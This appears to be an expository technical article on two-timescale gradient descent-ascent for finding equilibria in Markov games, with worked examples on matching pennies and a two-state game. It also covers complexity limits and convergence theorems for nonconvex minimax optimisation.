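# Two-timescale gradient descent-ascent for finding equilibria in Markov games with parameterised policies

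## Markov games, parameterised policies and gradient descent-ascent

Two-timescale gradient descent-ascent trains two opposed sets of parameters at once. One set takes small gradient steps down an objective while the other takes much larger steps up it. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, use it to look for equilibria, which are combinations of behaviour from which no agent gains by changing its own part alone. The two speeds differ because players who all learn at the same speed can keep cycling in response to one another without settling. The setting is the Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as the "stochastic game".

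### A game with two states

Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, defines a Markov game by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions for each player, a reward function for each player, transition probabilities, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a distribution $\rho$ over starting states. At every step the players choose actions simultaneously. Player $i$ receives a reward $r_i(s,a)$ that depends on the state $s$ and all players' actions $a$, and the environment draws the next state from $P(s' \mid s,a)$. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so the total reward stays finite even if play never ends. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, drop the discount and let the game stop with positive probability after each step. A constant stopping probability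 of $1-\gamma$ gives the same expected total reward as discounting by $\gamma$.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through an example small enough to check by hand. It has two states, here A and B, and two players, Row and Column, with two actions each. Whatever they do, play moves from A to B and from B back to A, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Row's rewards are

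$$\text{at A: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{at B: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

State A is a game of matching pennies. Row wins one unit if the two actions match and loses one if they differ. Column receives the negative of Row's reward, so the game is zero-sum. A general-sum game does not require the rewards to be related in this way, and it can have any number of players.

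A policy gives the probability that a player chooses each action in each state. The policies here are stationary, meaning that they depend only on the current state. Suppose Row plays its first action with probability 0.8 in both states, and Column plays its first action with probability 0.25 in both. Row's average reward is then $-0.3$ at A and $1.75$ at B. The value function $V(s)$ is Row's expected discounted total reward when play starts in $s$. It solves two linear equations, $V(A) = -0.3 + 0.9\,V(B)$ and $V(B) = 1.75 + 0.9\,V(A)$, so $V(A) = 6.71$ and $V(B) = 7.79$.

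The discounted state visitation distribution, $d(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s)$, gives the share of discounted time that play spends in each state. When play starts from A, the shares are 0.526 for A and 0.474 for B. Weighting the average rewards by these shares and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives 6.71 again.

### Best responses and exploitability

A best response is a policy that maximises one player's payoff while the others' policies stay fixed. Finding one is a single-player problem, because opponents with fixed policies can be treated as part of the environment's randomness. It is even easier in the example, where actions do not affect which state comes next, so each player can optimise one state at a time.

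Against Column's 0.25, Row's best response is its second action at A (average reward 0.5) and its first at B (2.25). This policy earns Row 13.29 starting from A, a gain of 6.58. Against Row's 0.8, Column's best response is its second action at A and its first at B, which limits Row's average reward to $-0.6$ and $0.4$ respectively. Row's total falls to $-1.26$, a gain of 7.97 for Column. The exploitability of the pair, the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone, is 14.55.

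A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every policy is a best response to the others, so its exploitability is zero. In an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own policy; the pair above is one only if $\varepsilon \geq 7.97$. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines approximate equilibria of zero-sum games by the sum of the players' gains, while others bound each player's gain separately. With $n$ players, the two conventions differ by at most a factor of $n$.

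Shapley proved that in a two-player zero-sum Markov game the most Row can guarantee equals the least to which Column can hold it, so the order in which they commit to policies makes no difference. This common number is the value of the game, which is 4.74 from A in the example. At equilibrium both players mix evenly at A, and at B Row mixes evenly while Column plays its first action two thirds of the time. The original pair of policies earned Row 6.71, more than the value, because Column's policy was weak. Row's policy guarantees only $-1.26$, which is six units below the value. Rewards observed in training are therefore a poor measure of distance from equilibrium.

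Fink and Takahashi proved in 1964 that every general-sum game with finitely many states, actions and players has a stationary equilibrium. A stationary equilibrium is Markov perfect if no player can gain by deviating, whatever the starting state.

### Parameters and their gradients

With many states, or with a neural network as the policy, each player holds a vector of parameters $\theta$ and improves it by following a gradient. Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, describe two common choices. In the direct parameterisation the parameters are the probabilities themselves, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \theta(s,a)$, and after each step the algorithm must project them back onto the set of valid distributions. The softmax parameterisation,

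$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp \theta(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp \theta(s,a')},$$

needs no projection, and a network's output can replace the table $\theta(s,a)$. Its drawback is that the gradient for an action carries a factor $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, so learning almost stops for actions the policy rarely takes. Cen and Chi cite a single-player construction by Li and colleagues in which softmax gradient ascent needs a number of steps doubly exponential in $1/(1-\gamma)$ just to come within 0.15 of the optimum.

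Whatever the parameterisation, the policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta V(\rho) = \sum_{s} \frac{d(s)}{1-\gamma} \sum_{a} Q(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the player's expected total if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ now and everyone follows their policies afterwards. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_\theta$ times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the inner sum is also the average of $Q \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the actions that the policy draws, so a player can estimate it from sampled play. With two actions, a single probability per state is parameter enough. Write $p_A$ and $p_B$ for Row's probabilities of its first action and $q_A$ and $q_B$ for Column's. The derivative of $V(A)$ with respect to $p_A$ is then $d(A)/(1-\gamma)$ times the difference in $Q$ between Row's two actions, which comes to $-5.26$. With respect to $p_B$ it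 is $+11.84$. Row should play its first action less often at A and more often at B.

Computing this exactly requires the transition probabilities and the opponent's policy. The REINFORCE estimator, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, needs only a record of play. A player runs one episode and multiplies its total reward by the sum of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ over all steps. In the version of the example that stops with probability 0.1 after each step, suppose both players choose their first action at A (reward 1), then Row chooses its first and Column its second at B (reward 3), and play stops. The total reward is 4 and the log-derivative for Row's choice at A is $1/0.8$, so the estimate for $p_A$ is $+5$. The estimator is right on average but can be badly wrong on a single episode, as it is here, where the true derivative is $-5.26$.

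The gradient estimate gets noisier as action probabilities shrink, because the log-derivative for an action of probability $p$ is of order $1/p$. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore mix a little uniform exploration into both players' policies. It is also common to subtract the state's value from $Q(s,a)$, which lowers the variance of the estimate without changing its mean.

### Why changing states make the problem harder

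In a one-shot matrix game with payoff matrix $M$, Row's expected payoff is $\sum_{i,j} p_i M_{ij} q_j$. This is bilinear, meaning linear in each player's probabilities when the other's are fixed. A linear function is both convex and concave, so the minimiser faces a convex problem and the maximiser a concave one, and the classical theory of minimax problems applies. The payoff in the two-state game is also bilinear, because no action affects how much time play spends in each state.

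Now change one rule. At A, Row's first action keeps play at A, and only the second moves it to B. Let Column mix evenly at A, so that Row earns zero there whatever it does, and let Column play its first action a third of the time at B, so that Row's first action earns 2 there and its second earns 0. With $m = 1 - p_A$ for the probability that Row moves on,

$$V(A) = \frac{1.8\, m\, p_B}{0.1 + 0.09\, m}.$$

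The product $m\,p_B$ appears because Row gains from moving to B only if it also acts well there. The value is 0 at $(m, p_B) = (0,0)$ and 9.47 at $(1,1)$, but at the midpoint $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ it is 3.10, below the average of the two ends, so the function is not concave. It is not convex either, because the value is 0 at both $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, which have the same midpoint. If Column's action decides the move instead, the minimiser's problem can also be neither convex nor concave.

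A second difficulty is that both derivatives are zero at $(0,0)$, although a policy worth 9.47 exists. Row never visits B, so it can't learn how to act there, and because it acts badly at B, it gains nothing by visiting. Convergence proofs need an assumption that rules out such points, usually a lower bound on how often play starts in the states that matter.

Even a game with a single state can have a payoff that is not bilinear in the players' policies if actions affect when the game ends. Daskalakis and colleagues use von Neumann's ratio game, whose payoff is $\langle x, Ry\rangle / \langle x, Sy\rangle$, with rewards in the matrix $R$ and stopping probabilities in $S$. In their two-action example, the minimiser's payoff is convex in its own policy against one of the opponent's actions and concave against the other. *Symmetric (Optimistic) Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-agent Learning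 with Parameter Convergence* (2022) shows that softmax parameterisation has a similar effect in matrix games, which have no dynamics. In matching pennies, the payoff becomes a product of two S-shaped functions.

### Simultaneous, alternating and nested updates

Let $x$ be the parameters of the minimising player and $y$ those of the maximising player, with step sizes $\eta_x$ and $\eta_y$, and let $\mathcal{P}$ stand for projection onto valid parameters. Simultaneous gradient descent-ascent (GDA) computes both gradients at the current point:

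$$x_{t+1} = \mathcal{P}\big(x_t - \eta_x \nabla_x V(x_t, y_t)\big), \qquad y_{t+1} = \mathcal{P}\big(y_t + \eta_y \nabla_y V(x_t, y_t)\big).$$

In alternating GDA one player moves first and the other responds to the updated parameters:

$$y_{t+1} = \mathcal{P}\big(y_t + \eta_y \nabla_y V(x_t, y_t)\big), \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathcal{P}\big(x_t - \eta_x \nabla_x V(x_t, y_{t+1})\big).$$

Nested GDA repeats the ascent step until $y$ is close to a best response, and only then moves $x$:

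$$y_{t+1} \approx \arg\max_y V(x_t, y), \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathcal{P}\big(x_t - \eta_x \nabla_x V(x_t, y_{t+1})\big).$$

One round on the original two-state game shows how much the choice matters. The column player is the minimiser, so $x = (q_A, q_B)$ and $y = (p_A, p_B)$. Both players start from the policies above, and every gradient step has size 0.01.

| Update rule | Column's $q_A$ | Column's $q_B$ |
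|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Simultaneous | 0.187 | 0.335 |
| Alternating | 0.198 | 0.369 |
| Nested | 0.355 | 0.392 |
| Equilibrium | 0.500 | 0.667 |

Under the simultaneous and alternating rules, $q_A$ moves away from its equilibrium value because Column is exploiting a temporary mistake by Row. Under the nested rule, Row has already corrected the mistake, so both of Column's probabilities move toward their equilibrium values.

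The inner loop requires a lot of computation, though, and the players have to take turns. A two-timescale rule keeps the simple simultaneous update but makes the learning-rate ratio $\eta_y/\eta_x$ large, so that $y$ stays near a best response while $x$ changes slowly. Daskalakis and colleagues describe it as a softened form of gradient descent against a best-responding opponent. In other designs, the fast parameters are deviation parameters, which represent each player's best alternative policy rather than an opponent's policy.

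### What a convergence guarantee covers

A run produces a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and each iterate has some error $e(x_t)$, for example how far the policy's guaranteed payoff falls short of the value of the game. A last-iterate guarantee bounds $e(x_N)$, the error of the final parameters. An average-iterate guarantee bounds $\frac1N \sum_t e(x_t)$, which is the expected error of an iterate picked uniformly at random. A best-iterate guarantee bounds only $\min_t e(x_t)$, so some iterate in the run is good, but finding it means computing best responses to many candidates.

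Averaging the policies' errors is different from averaging the policies. Garrido-Merchán runs fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the opponent's past frequencies, on matching pennies for twenty thousand steps. The frequencies come within 0.0025 of one half, but the policy at every step is a pure action, which an opponent who knows it can always beat. In a matrix game a user can play the averaged policy because the payoff is bilinear. That argument fails in a Markov game, so an average-iterate guarantee there has to bound the errors of the individual policies.

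Guarantees also differ in what they assume about gradients. Cen and Chi assume exact gradients throughout their survey and bound the number of iterations. Daskalakis and colleagues estimate gradients with REINFORCE and bound the number of episodes played. This kind of result is stronger for a learner who does not know the game, because the proof must also control the sampling noise.

### The limit set by computational complexity

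No choice of step sizes is likely to give an efficient method for all Markov games. The obstacle is the complexity class PPAD. Its defining problem involves an enormous directed graph of lines and cycles, which can be explored only through procedures that return a node's predecessor and successor. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another end. One always exists, but following the line can take exponentially many steps. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) summarises the standard belief that problems as hard as this one have no polynomial-time algorithm.

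Computing a Nash equilibrium is such a problem. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved this for games with four players, others soon extended the proof to three, and *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) extended it to two. The problem is at least as hard in Markov games because, as *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) points out, a Markov game with one state and $\gamma = 0$ is a matrix game. Even a loose approximation can be hard to find. In *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026), Deng, Li and colleagues consider games with payoffs between 0 and 1, where every profile is a 1-Nash equilibrium. They show that for any fixed $\varepsilon$ below 1, there is a constant number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm can find an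 $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, assuming that the line-following problem takes close to exponential time.

A natural weaker goal is the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal coordinates the players' actions and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. Linear programming finds one efficiently in a matrix game. However, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that stationary coarse correlated equilibria are PPAD-hard to approximate in Markov games, even with two players who take turns, a constant discount factor and a constant error. Their proof was unconditional when the equilibrium must hold from every state, but relied on the PCP for PPAD conjecture when the equilibrium is judged only on average over starting states. An OpenAI preprint of 2026, which Deng and colleagues cite, reports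 a proof of that conjecture. If policies may also depend on the time step, Daskalakis and colleagues give a learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time.

Related obstacles apply to learning rules themselves. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) considers two families of learning dynamics and shows that if a rule whose steps take little computation always reached a Nash equilibrium, complexity classes that most researchers believe to be distinct would be equal. The problem is easier in two-player zero-sum games, where Farina notes that approximate equilibria are tractable as long as $\gamma$ is bounded away from 1. Convergence proofs for gradient methods therefore either restrict the game, to zero-sum play or to a team facing one adversary, or establish convergence to a weaker target, such as a stationary point of the exploitability.

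## Why the learning rates must differ: matching pennies and smooth minimax problems

Matching pennies, the game at state A of the earlier example, is small enough to follow step by step. Let Column play its first action with probability $(1+x)/2$ and Row with probability $(1+y)/2$. Both $x$ and $y$ then lie between $-1$ and $1$, zero stands for an even mix, and Row's expected payoff is

$$f(x,y) = xy.$$

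Column chooses $x$ to minimise this and Row chooses $y$ to maximise it. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$.

### Matching pennies at two speeds

Suppose first that nothing confines $x$ and $y$ to the interval. Simultaneous GDA then reads

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta_x y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta_y x_t.$$

If we measure each variable in units of the square root of its own step size, $u = x/\sqrt{\eta_x}$ and $v = y/\sqrt{\eta_y}$, then each step moves the point $(u,v)$ at right angles to the line joining it to the origin, by $\sqrt{\eta_x\eta_y}$ times its distance from the origin. By Pythagoras, that distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta_x\eta_y}$ at every step. The factor exceeds 1 for any positive step sizes, so smaller steps only slow the divergence, and no learning-rate ratio makes the iterates converge. With both rates at 0.1, the distance doubles about every 139 steps. Under alternating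 GDA, the iterates loop around the equilibrium without drifting outwards or approaching it.

Probabilities have bounds, however, and the bounds change the outcome. When the steps are small, the growth per step is negligible and the path nearly conserves the quantity

$$E = \eta_y x^2 + \eta_x y^2 .$$

Start with $x$ well above zero, so that Column favours its first action. Row's gradient is positive, so $y$ climbs to 1, where the projection holds it. Column's gradient is now 1, and $x$ falls by $\eta_x$ per step until it crosses zero. Only then does $y$ leave its bound. At that moment $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, so $E = \eta_x$, and from there on the path follows

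$$x^2 = \frac{\eta_x}{\eta_y}\,(1-y^2).$$

The curve reaches $y=-1$ when $x$ returns to zero, and then the same motion runs the other way. Column's error is largest when $y$ passes through zero, where $|x| = \sqrt{\eta_x/\eta_y}$. A run that starts closer to the equilibrium follows a smaller loop that slowly widens until $y$ touches its bounds.

| Ratio $\eta_y/\eta_x$ | Largest error of $x$ in the cycle | Column's probability of its first action | Steps to bring $x$ from 1 to 0 |
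|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | 0 to 1 | 16 |
| 100 | about 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | about 1,000 |
| 10,000 | about 0.01 | 0.495 to 0.505 | about 100,000 |

At equal learning rates, Column's policy swings between its two pure actions forever. This is the simplest case of the cycling that Daskalakis and colleagues describe, in which every iterate stays a constant distance from equilibrium. A larger ratio between the rates shrinks Column's swings, but slowly. Ten times the accuracy requires a hundred times the ratio and a hundred times as many steps.

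Separating the learning rates does not help Row. At any ratio, $y$ keeps sweeping between $-1$ and $1$. Column could win at most $|y|$ against Row's current policy, so the exploitability of the pair, $|x|+|y|$, keeps returning to about 1. This happens because Row stays near a best response. Against an almost fair coin, a pure action does about as well as any other response, but it is also the easiest policy to exploit. The fast player can therefore respond well and still have a bad policy, so guarantees of this type cover only the slow player. The same is true of the result that Daskalakis and colleagues prove for Markov games. They note that a second run with the speeds exchanged covers the other player, which doubles the total work.

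### A race with a finite threshold

In matching pennies, the slow player's error falls gradually as the ratio grows. In other problems, a particular ratio separates convergence from divergence. Take

$$f(x,y) = -x^2 + 2xy - \tfrac12 y^2 .$$

If $y$ stays at 0, the payoff is $-x^2$, and gradient descent moves $x$ away from the origin. If $y$ moves to its best response $y = 2x$, the payoff becomes $-x^2 + 4x^2 - 2x^2 = x^2$, and gradient descent moves $x$ back towards the origin. Whether the origin attracts or repels depends on how fast $y$ adjusts relative to $x$.

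Write $r = \eta_y/\eta_x$. For very small steps, with time measured in units of $1/\eta_x$ steps, GDA follows the linear system

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix} x\\ y\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2\\ 2r & -r\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x\\ y\end{pmatrix}.$$

A system of two linear differential equations settles at zero exactly when its matrix has a negative trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) and a positive determinant. The determinant here is $2r$, which is always positive. The trace is $2 - r$, because the minimiser pushes outwards with strength 2 and the maximiser damps the motion with strength $r$. So the system settles at the origin only if $r > 2$, meaning that $y$ learns more than twice as fast as $x$.

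The same holds for finite steps. With $\eta_x = 0.01$ and $r = 1$, the matrix has eigenvalues $\tfrac12(1\pm i\sqrt7)$, and each step multiplies the distance from the origin by 1.0051 on average. The iterates spiral outwards, and their distance doubles about every 137 steps. With $r = 4$, the eigenvalues are $-1\pm i\sqrt7$, the factor is 0.9904, and the distance halves about every 72 steps. The discrete threshold is slightly above the continuous one, at $2/(1-2\eta_x) \approx 2.04$, because each finite step overshoots.

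The origin in this problem is not a Nash equilibrium, since the minimiser gains by leaving it while $y$ stays put. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, introduced a concept that fits it better. They treat the minimiser as moving first and the maximiser as responding. A point $(x^*, y^*)$ is a local minimax point if $y^*$ is a local maximum of $f(x^*, \cdot)$, and $x^*$ is a local minimum of the payoff that remains after the maximiser has adjusted $y$ within a small neighbourhood. That neighbourhood may be larger than the one in which $x$ moves, provided that it shrinks to nothing along with it. For a smooth function, two conditions on the second derivatives are enough at a point where both gradients vanish:

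$$f_{yy} < 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_{xx} - \frac{f_{xy}^2}{f_{yy}} > 0 .$$

When $x$ and $y$ are vectors, the derivatives become matrices and the inequalities become definiteness conditions. The second expression is the curvature the minimiser faces once the maximiser responds. In the quadratic it equals $-2 + 4 = 2$, although $f_{xx}$ alone is $-2$. A local Nash equilibrium requires $f_{xx} \ge 0$, so every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, but the converse is false.

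Jin and colleagues proved that as the learning-rate ratio goes to infinity, the stable fixed points of GDA become exactly the strict local minimax points, apart from points where $f_{yy}$ is singular. They also showed that no single ratio works for all functions. For example, in the quadratic with scalar $x$ and $y$ and negative $f_{xx}$, the ratio must exceed $|f_{xx}|/|f_{yy}|$, which can be arbitrarily large.

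The algorithm needs a finite ratio to run. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, show when one is enough. Consider a point where both gradients are zero and neither $f_{yy}$ nor the minimiser's adjusted curvature is singular. They prove that there is a finite threshold beyond which every ratio makes the point stable if and only if the point is a strict local minimax point. When $x$ and $y$ are single numbers, the threshold is the ratio at which the trace changes sign. When they are vectors, Fiez and Ratliff build a polynomial in the ratio that is zero whenever an eigenvalue reaches the boundary between stability and instability, and the threshold is its largest positive root. One of their introductory examples contains the quadratic above with the sign of $y$ reversed, and their method gives a threshold of exactly 2.

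Separation also destabilises resting points that GDA should not converge to. Their other example contains $x^2 + 2xy + \tfrac12 y^2$. When $x = 0$, the maximiser's worst choice is $y = 0$, and moving away from it would increase the payoff without limit. The trace is now $r - 2$, so GDA still converges to the origin with equal rates but moves away from it once $r$ exceeds 2. Fiez and Ratliff prove that every such spurious point becomes unstable beyond some finite ratio, although the value they compute for this ratio can be higher than necessary.

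Too large a ratio also requires a small step for $x$. Fiez and Ratliff give the largest stable step for $x$ as the minimum of $2\,\mathrm{Re}(\lambda)/|\lambda|^2$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the system with its sign reversed. For the quadratic, this limit falls from 0.25 at a ratio of 4 to 0.021 at a ratio of 100, because $y$ overshoots if its step is too long.

The theorem is local, so it only describes the iterates once they are near the point, and the neighbourhood in which it applies could be arbitrarily small. It doesn't rule out cycles elsewhere, and computing the threshold requires the second derivatives at a point the learner hasn't found yet. The theorem doesn't apply to matching pennies, because $f_{yy} = 0$ there.

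Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, expressed the threshold through the condition number $\kappa = L/\mu$. Here $L$ bounds the second derivatives near the point and $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the payoff in $y$. Their hard example is

$$f(x,y) = -\tfrac{L}{2}x^2 + Lxy - \tfrac{\mu}{2}y^2,$$

which becomes the quadratic above when $L = 2$ and $\mu = 1$. At any ratio up to $\kappa$, GDA fails to converge locally from some starting points, whatever the step size. At $2\kappa$ or more, it converges at a geometric rate, and the number of steps grows in proportion to the ratio. The best ratio near a solution is therefore of order $\kappa$.

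### Step sizes that separate over time

Running two coupled recursions at different speeds is older than its use in games. *Stochastic approximation with two time scales* (Borkar, 1997) studies pairs of updates in which each variable moves along a noisy estimate of a direction that depends on both. Both step-size sequences must have an infinite sum, so that the iterates can travel any distance, and a finite sum of squares, so that the noise averages out. To separate the time scales, the slow step size divided by the fast one must also tend to zero. Step sizes of $1/t$ (slow) and $1/t^{2/3}$ (fast) satisfy these conditions.

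Under these conditions the slow variable eventually becomes almost constant relative to the fast one, so the fast variable settles at the point that this constant determines. The slow variable can then be analysed as if the fast one had already settled, which splits the analysis into two simpler problems, one for each variable. The result describes the limit but gives no number of steps. *Convergence Rate of Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Konda and Tsitsiklis, 2004) later derived the long-run distribution of the errors when both updates are linear. Reinforcement learning also uses the method within a single player, with fast value estimates and a slow policy.

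Generative adversarial networks (GANs) brought the rule to a wider audience. A GAN has a generator network that produces artificial samples, such as images, and a discriminator network that learns to tell them from real ones. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) gave the two networks separate learning rates and applied Borkar's theory to prove convergence to a local Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes much of what is difficult in training a GAN, namely that the discriminator converges to a minimum of its loss for each fixed generator and that the generator converges when it faces that discriminator.

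When the two step sizes decrease at different rates, the fast player may settle so completely that the slow one receives hardly any useful gradient and stalls, as Fiez and Ratliff discuss. With steps of $1/t$ and $1/t^{2/3}$, the fast step is also only 100 times the slow one after a million steps, by which time the slow step has shrunk to one millionth. Fiez and Ratliff therefore use one decreasing schedule for both players and multiply the fast player's step by a constant above the threshold. Close to a strict local minimax point, this method still converges with probability 1 under noisy gradients.

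Experiments with GANs give mixed evidence on how much timescale separation matters in practice. Li and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs with both learning rates at 0.001 and obtained good images. Fiez and Ratliff trained on photographs and faces and found that the ratio of the learning rates made a marked difference, and that its best value depended on how strongly they regularised the discriminator. A threshold derived from the worst function in a class need not apply to the networks that people train.

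### Descending the value function

Local theorems leave open how long a run takes from an arbitrary start. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024) answer this in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* for payoffs that are concave in $y$ and arbitrary in $x$. The results for smooth payoffs first appeared in 2020. The journal version, published in 2025, simplifies the proofs and adds results for payoffs that are not smooth.

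In the smooth case, the gradient of $f$ changes by at most $\ell$ times the distance moved, and $y$ ranges over a convex set of diameter $D$. Concavity in $y$ is a substantial restriction, but without some such structure even deciding whether an approximate min-max point exists is NP-hard. The analysis turns on the function

$$\Phi(x) = \max_{y} f(x,y),$$

the payoff that $x$ concedes to a best-responding opponent. It is the value function of the minimax problem, as distinct from the value $V(s)$ of a state. If the algorithm could compute $\Phi$ and its gradient, the minimiser could ignore the opponent and run ordinary gradient descent. Two-timescale GDA does this approximately, with the current $y_t$ standing in for the best response.

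Consider first payoffs that are strongly concave in $y$, with curvature at least $\mu$ everywhere, and let $\kappa = \ell/\mu$. Each $x$ then has a single best response $y^*(x)$, which moves at most $\kappa$ times as far as $x$ does. The function $\Phi$ is differentiable, and its gradient is $\nabla_x f(x, y^*(x))$. The only error in the minimiser's step therefore comes from the tracking error,

$$\delta_t = \| y^*(x_t) - y_t \|^2 .$$

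Lin and colleagues show that it obeys

$$\delta_t \le \Big(1 - \frac{1}{2\kappa} + 4\kappa^3\ell^2\eta_x^2\Big)\,\delta_{t-1} + 4\kappa^3\eta_x^2\,\|\nabla\Phi(x_{t-1})\|^2 .$$

One ascent step with $\eta_y = 1/\ell$ removes a fraction of about $1/(2\kappa)$ of the old error. The movement of $x$ adds new error, in proportion to the square of its step size. For the removal to win, $4\kappa^3\ell^2\eta_x^2$ must be well below $1/(2\kappa)$, which forces $\eta_x$ down to the order of $1/(\kappa^2\ell)$. Lin and colleagues choose

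$$\eta_x = \frac{1}{16(\kappa+1)^2\ell}, \qquad \eta_y = \frac1\ell,$$

a ratio of $16(\kappa+1)^2$. With this choice, the movement of $x$ puts back at most $1/(64\kappa)$ of the old error. Adding up the inequality over a whole run gives

$$\sum_t \delta_t \;\lesssim\; 2\kappa\,\delta_0 + \frac{1}{31\,\ell^2}\sum_t \|\nabla\Phi(x_t)\|^2 .$$

The change in $\Phi$ over the run is at most

$$-\frac{7\eta_x}{16}\sum_t\|\nabla\Phi(x_t)\|^2 + \frac{9\eta_x\ell^2}{16}\sum_t\delta_t .$$

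Substituting the bound on the tracking errors into the last term cancels only about 4% of the decrease. The rest must come out of a finite budget, because $\Phi$ can't fall by more than $\Delta_\Phi$, the gap between its starting value and its minimum. So the average of $\|\nabla\Phi(x_t)\|^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ steps. The algorithm reaches a point where $\|\nabla\Phi\| \le \epsilon$ after a number of gradient evaluations of order

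$$\frac{\kappa^2\ell\Delta_\Phi + \kappa\ell^2D^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Noisy gradients increase the total number of gradient samples needed. Lin and colleagues average a batch of about $\kappa\sigma^2/\epsilon^2$ samples at each step, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one sample, and their bound on the total becomes $\kappa^3\epsilon^{-4}$. Their argument also works with one sample per step, but the bound then worsens to $\kappa^3\epsilon^{-5}$.

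The prescribed ratio is conservative. In the quadratic example, $\ell \approx 3.56$ and $\mu = 1$, so the formula gives a ratio of about 333, although a ratio slightly above 2 would be enough.

### When the best response jumps

The argument above fails for matching pennies because the game is concave in $y$ but not strongly concave. Row's best response is $-1$ for every negative $x$ and $1$ for every positive $x$, so it jumps when $x$ crosses zero, however small the movement, and even a fast player cannot stay close to it.

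Lin and colleagues measure the tracking error in payoff instead,

$$\Delta_t = \Phi(x_t) - f(x_t, y_t),$$

which is what the fast player loses by not best-responding. In matching pennies this is $|x| - xy$, and it never exceeds $2|x|$. On the cycle at ratio 100, $y$ can be as far as 2 from its best response, yet Row forgoes at most 0.2 in payoff. The slow player's steps need only this weaker form of tracking.

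To bound the average of $\Delta_t$, they cut the run into blocks of $B$ steps. Within a block, $x$ moves by at most $B\eta_x L$, where $L$ bounds the slope of $f$ in $x$, so $y$ climbs a concave function that hardly changes. Gradient ascent on a fixed concave function closes the gap at a rate of $1/B$. Together,

$$\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_t \;\le\; \eta_x (B+1) L^2 + \frac{\ell D^2}{2B} + \frac{\Delta_0}{T+1}.$$

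In a longer block, $y$ has more time to catch up, but $x$ also drifts further. The best block length $B$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\eta_x}$, which leaves an average loss of order $LD\sqrt{\ell\eta_x}$.

There is a second obstacle. In matching pennies $\Phi(x) = |x|$, which has a corner at its minimum. Its slope is $1$ or $-1$ everywhere else, however close $x$ comes to zero, so a small gradient cannot serve as a sign of progress. Lin and colleagues use the Moreau envelope, which rounds off such corners:

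$$\Phi_{\lambda}(x) = \min_{w}\Big\{\Phi(w) + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\|w - x\|^2\Big\}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{2\ell}.$$

For $\Phi(x) = |x|$ and $\ell = 1$, the envelope equals $x^2$ when $|x|\le\tfrac12$ and $|x|-\tfrac14$ beyond that. Its gradient is $2x$ when $|x|\le\tfrac12$, so it shrinks as $x$ approaches the equilibrium. In general, a point where the envelope's gradient is at most $\epsilon$ lies within $\epsilon/(2\ell)$ of another point at which $\Phi$ itself has a generalised slope of at most $\epsilon$. The algorithm finds a nearly stationary point in this sense.

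The exponents follow from combining these two pieces. The average squared gradient of the envelope is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\Delta_\Phi}{\eta_x T} + \ell\cdot LD\sqrt{\ell\eta_x},$$

plus smaller terms. To bring the second term down to $\epsilon^2$, $\eta_x$ has to be of order $\epsilon^4$. The first term then needs $T$ of order $\epsilon^{-6}$. The table gives the rates for smooth payoffs, leaving out constants and, in the concave rows, everything except $\epsilon$.

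| Payoff in $y$ | Gradients | Slow step $\eta_x$ | Ratio $\eta_y/\eta_x$ | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | Exact | $1/(\kappa^2\ell)$ | $\kappa^2$ | $\kappa^2\epsilon^{-2}$ |
| Strongly concave | Noisy, in batches | $1/(\kappa^2\ell)$ | $\kappa^2$ | $\kappa^3\epsilon^{-4}$ |
| Concave | Exact | $\epsilon^4$ | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | $\epsilon^{-6}$ |
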